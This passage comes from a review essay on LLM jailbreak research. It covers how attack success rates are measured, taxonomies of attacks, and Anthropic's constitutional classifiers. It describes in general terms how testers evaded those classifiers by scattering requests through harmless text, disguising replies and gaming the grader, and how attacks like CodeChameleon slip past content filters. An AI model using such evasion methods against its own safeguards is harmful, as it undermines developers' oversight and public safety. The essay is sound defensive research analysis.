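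The ranking of attacks has a similar problem. On the five open models, GCG averages 57% and PAIR 53%, but PAIR ranks higher because its overall average of 64% includes other models. GCG has no results on those models because it needs access to a model's gradients. Another attack, which varies the settings a model uses to choose words, ranks third at 68%, but it got 50 tries at each question, while the others were judged on a single reply.

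The number of tries affected Xu and colleagues' results even more. They put each of 60 questions into 77 templates and ran each combination five times, for a total of 385 attempts per question. On Llama 2, at least one attempt worked for 50 of the questions, so the attack success rate was 83%, although only 3.3% of the individual attempts worked. When they changed a single formatting marker around the prompt, the two figures rose to 100% and 14%. Two teams could therefore test the same model with the same templates and report very different numbers without either making a mistake. Peng and colleagues complain that results from different papers can't be compared, but they give no example as clear as this one.

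### How later surveys changed the question

Later surveys focus more on the system around the model. Mao and colleagues (2025) organise attacks by target, moving from text models to models that take other inputs and then to agents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (June 2026) follow the layers of an application built on a model. This arrangement makes indirect injection much harder to overlook, because documents and tools have their own place in it. It also suggests defences outside the model. For example, if an assistant has to ask its user before forwarding a file, an attacker gains less by fooling the assistant.

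Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead argue that earlier surveys explain how attacks work but not why, and they classify 43 methods by the weakness each exploits. Their criticism applies to the taxonomy of Peng and colleagues, which separates attacks that have the same cause. It is less fair as a description of earlier work as a whole, because Wei and colleagues had sorted jailbreaks by cause in 2023, and one of the three categories used by Xu and colleagues consists of attacks that exploit gaps in training.

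Some independent evidence suggests that sorting by cause is useful. Wei and colleagues' explanation implies that ciphers and rare languages should work best on capable models, and Chu and colleagues found roughly this. Questions in a common text encoding succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and at most 15% of the time on the other seven models. Translation into Zulu succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4 and 18% on Vicuna, a much smaller model. A taxonomy by cause would have predicted this pattern, while the categories "prompt-based" and "multilingual" give no indication of which models are vulnerable. However, a taxonomy by cause depends on the accuracy of its explanations, and for commercial models nobody outside the companies can check these against the training process. Sorting by entry point remains usable even if the explanations are wrong.

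There is still a good case for a broad review, because experiments are expensive, go out of date and cover only some attacks. Xu and colleagues left out GPT-4 because of the cost, after GPT-3.5 alone had required 79,314 queries. They found that human-written templates were among the most effective attacks, but in later tests by Chu and colleagues the best-known template succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and never on Llama 3. Chu and colleagues also report that public collections list more than 200 jailbreak attacks, of which they could test 17. None of the 17 uses an image, poisoned training data or an instruction hidden in a web page, so someone who read only the experimental papers could easily conclude that jailbreaking always means typing text into a chatbot.

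A broad review can easily correct that impression, and Peng and colleagues do so for images, languages and backdoors. But without comparable measurements, a review can't show which gaps matter most. Their list covers self-reminders and adversarial images at about the same length, and a research funder couldn't tell from it that self-reminders had little effect on most attacks.

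## Work on the gaps in 2025 and 2026, and the survey's revision of May 2026

Of the eight gaps on the 2024 list, automatic detection has probably had the clearest progress. Peng and colleagues gave self-reminders as an example of it, although self-reminders don't detect anything. Three months after the survey, researchers at Anthropic published a large test of safety classifiers trained for detection.

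### Safety classifiers on inputs and outputs

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) add an input classifier and an output classifier to a Claude model. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. It can catch harmful text however the attacker obtained it, unless the text is disguised, so the input classifier also blocks prompts that tell the model to encode its reply.

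The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model without safety training write prompts and replies on both kinds of topic. They then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting to collect real attacks.

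Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on almost every question in a subject. About 183 people took an active part, together spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten. The best reports mostly exploited the automated grader, either by rewording a question until it looked innocent or by drawing out very long replies that scored points for their length.

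However, the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5% in automated tests with questions about chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. But the human attackers had worked on the early version, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence about the security of the practical one.

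*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that this was a real problem. Testers attacking a usable system of the older design found four universal jailbreaks, spending an average of 27 hours on each. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless text. Others made the model answer in disguised terms that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. Such attacks are less useful to the attacker because they make the model worse at its task. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

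Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute to select which conversations it should check. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals the model computes anyway while writing its reply. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

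In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about these weapons.

| System | Testers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
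| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in added computation is the most convincing result. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but they measured the older design at 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

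The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But they would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries even if the system were only as secure as the exchange classifier, and about a 12% chance if it were only as secure as the older design. Both figures assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate. The table also omits that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

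These tests cover one small group of extremely dangerous subjects. They don't show how well the same method would work for fraud or harassment, where the line between permitted and forbidden requests is harder to draw.

### Filters from other developers

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested a wider range of harms. They collected 417 harmful prompts, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and ran ten known attacks on models with input and output filters. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. They argue that earlier papers may have exaggerated the practical danger of jailbreaks by testing models without the filters that usually accompany them.

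That argument is reasonable, but "at least one filter" is a generous standard because a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, disguises a request as a programming task. When Xin and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of the attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter, 20% got past LlamaGuard and none got past Prompt-Guard. A developer could run several filters together, but five filters that each wrongly blocked a different 1% of harmless prompts would together block 5%. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless prompts alone.

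Most of these attacks also came from papers that had tested them on unfiltered models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that attackers typically develop new ways around defences that used to work.

### The position in late 2026

By 2026, safeguards were one of the ways commercial models differed from each other. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June and also made Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict safeguards. Within days, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable.

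In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing. The published tests of Anthropic's classifiers cover only part of that risk. They were about weapons, but the newer models are also very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and a security engineer and a criminal may ask for exactly the same help with those.

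### Measuring attacks and defences

Evaluation has improved more slowly. In their *SoK* survey of May 2026, Feiyue Xu and colleagues (not the Xu who ran the 2024 experiments) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. They report that 20 of the 28 measured attacks by success rate alone, although their comparison table seems to show 18. The survey by Peng and colleagues is one of the exceptions because it also lists transferability and cost.

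Xu and colleagues then ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with an average attack success rate of 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 23% in their table, though their text gives about 17% for both. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B succeeded 62% of the time, slightly more often than on the older GPT-3.5. Even the two safest models were vulnerable to ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside an ordinary-looking task. It succeeded 69% of the time on o1-mini and 80% on Claude.

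Newer models might score well only because their developers trained them on the test questions, which came from HarmBench. Xu and colleagues checked this with new questions. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on Claude and 26% on o1-mini, compared with 36% to 59% on the four older models, so most of the advantage seems to be real. They also trained two older models on HarmBench to see whether that produced the same improvement. This check is harder to trust because all 13 of one model's results on HarmBench are identical to the other model's results on the new questions, which looks like a copying error.

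They tested five defences on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. To score them, they used a defence success rate,

$$\frac{a-d}{a},$$

where $a$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $d$ is the rate with it. The table shows some of the scores as percentages, with Mistral first and Llama second.

| Attack | Self-reminder | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (varies human-written templates) | 70 / 93 | 98 / 96 | 99 / 100 |
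| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 15 / 78 | 25 / 0 | 96 / 97 |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 15 / 62 | 21 / 52 | 32 / 46 |
| MultiJail (other languages) | 78 / 95 | 87 / 72 | 20 / 49 |

Hidden State Guard detects attacks from a model's internal signals, much like Anthropic's probe. It scored at least 96% against 11 of the 13 attacks but did badly against attacks in other languages or spread over several turns. LlamaGuard, which classifies the text itself, did much better on other languages. A developer who chose a defence by its average score would miss a large gap in its coverage. Self-reminders worked far better on Llama than on Mistral, probably because they depend on the model's existing safety training.

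Models have become better at handling harmful requests in other languages. MultiJail succeeded an average of 50% of the time on the four older models and 17% on the six newer ones. However, CipherChat, which uses ciphers, succeeded 43% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10% on GPT-3.5. This fits the older explanation that more capable models can understand disguised requests that their safety training doesn't cover.

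The defence success rate is useful for comparing defences on the same model and attack, but it doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. A defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 6% scores $(60-6)/60 = 0.9$. One that cuts it from 10% to 1% also scores $(10-1)/10 = 0.9$, although the remaining attack success rate is six times higher in the first case.

Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

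$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

or 63%. At 6% per attempt, an attacker would reach the same chance after about 16 attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time, and a company can close an account after several blocked prompts. An evaluation should therefore report how many attempts the attacker had and whether the defender could respond to them.

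Xu and colleagues also measured how consistently an attack works. This is a good idea, but they used the standard deviation of the attack's results, so an attack that always fails gets a perfect stability score. The measure only makes sense when read together with the success rate.

Their results on automated judges are more useful. On 300 human-labelled examples, a judge made up of several LLM agents gave an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. LlamaGuard was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster. A simple prompt asking an LLM whether an attack had succeeded was off by 11.66 points. The judges often erred because they relied on superficial cues, such as a reply beginning with "sure", or misread harmful material presented as fiction. An error of 8 or 12 points is larger than many of the differences researchers want to measure, so they should report which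 judge they used and how well it agreed with people.

### What Peng and colleagues changed in May 2026

The fourth version of the survey sorts attacks into six families instead of four:

- human-crafted attacks, such as role-play and ciphers
- optimization-based attacks, such as GCG and PAIR
- attacks that exploit access to the model
- attacks through images or other languages
- attacks by autonomous AI agents
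- attacks on a model's reasoning

Peng and colleagues say that this taxonomy follows JailbreakRadar in sorting attacks by how they are generated. That is true only of the first two families; the others depend on the attacker's access, the form of the input, who carries out the attack or which weakness it exploits. An attack by a reasoning model on another model's reasoning would belong in two families. The survey also still wrongly lists weak-to-strong jailbreaking as a backdoor attack and cites the wrong paper for HarmBench.

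They also add a group of "proactive" defences. One of these, LLM Salting, slightly changes the internal signal that controls refusal in each copy of a model, so that a jailbreak prepared on one copy is less likely to work on another. This could help against ready-made prompts, but an attacker who can query the altered copy could still develop a new jailbreak for it.

The list of research gaps grows from eight headings to eleven. The first new gap is the security of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which tampering with this reasoning cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. The second is autonomous attackers, and they cite a study in which reasoning models jailbroke other models in conversation with an overall success rate of 97%. Peng and colleagues don't say how many attempts were allowed, so the figure is hard to compare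 with other success rates. Both gaps are still good additions, because an attacker that works without human help makes repeated attempts much easier.

The third new gap, hidden bias in evaluation, is based on the "Silenced Bias" study by Himelstein and colleagues. Suppose a fairness test includes the question of which of two people, described only by their ethnic groups, is more likely to be a criminal. A model that has learned only to refuse such questions can look fair while still associating one group with crime. According to Peng and colleagues, the study found that standard fairness tests count refusal as a lack of bias, so safety training can make a biased model look unbiased.

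They then argue that such models are unreliable judges of safety tests in general. This goes further than the finding they describe, because a model could have a hidden ethnic bias and still correctly recognize bomb-making instructions. Xu and colleagues' comparison with human labels is more direct evidence of problems with automated judges, and it also shows that some judges are much better than others.

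Peng and colleagues also use the term "alignment regression" in two senses. In the discussion of autonomous attackers, it means that more capable reasoning models are better at breaking other models' safeguards. In the discussion of hidden bias, it means that fine-tuning a model for another task weakens its safety training. The 2024 list omitted this second problem, so adding it is an improvement, but it has little to do with hidden bias and would be easier to find under its own heading.

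The older gaps have hardly changed and still rest on evidence from 2024 and earlier. Self-reminders are still the only example of automatic detection, although Sharma and colleagues published their classifiers 16 months before the revision. The small test of system-prompt leaks from October 2024 remains, though Peng and colleagues now describe it explicitly as an illustration, not a systematic evaluation. Indirect prompt injection still has no heading. The new section on autonomous agents covers agents that attack other models, but not the risk of someone hijacking a user's agent through an email or web page.
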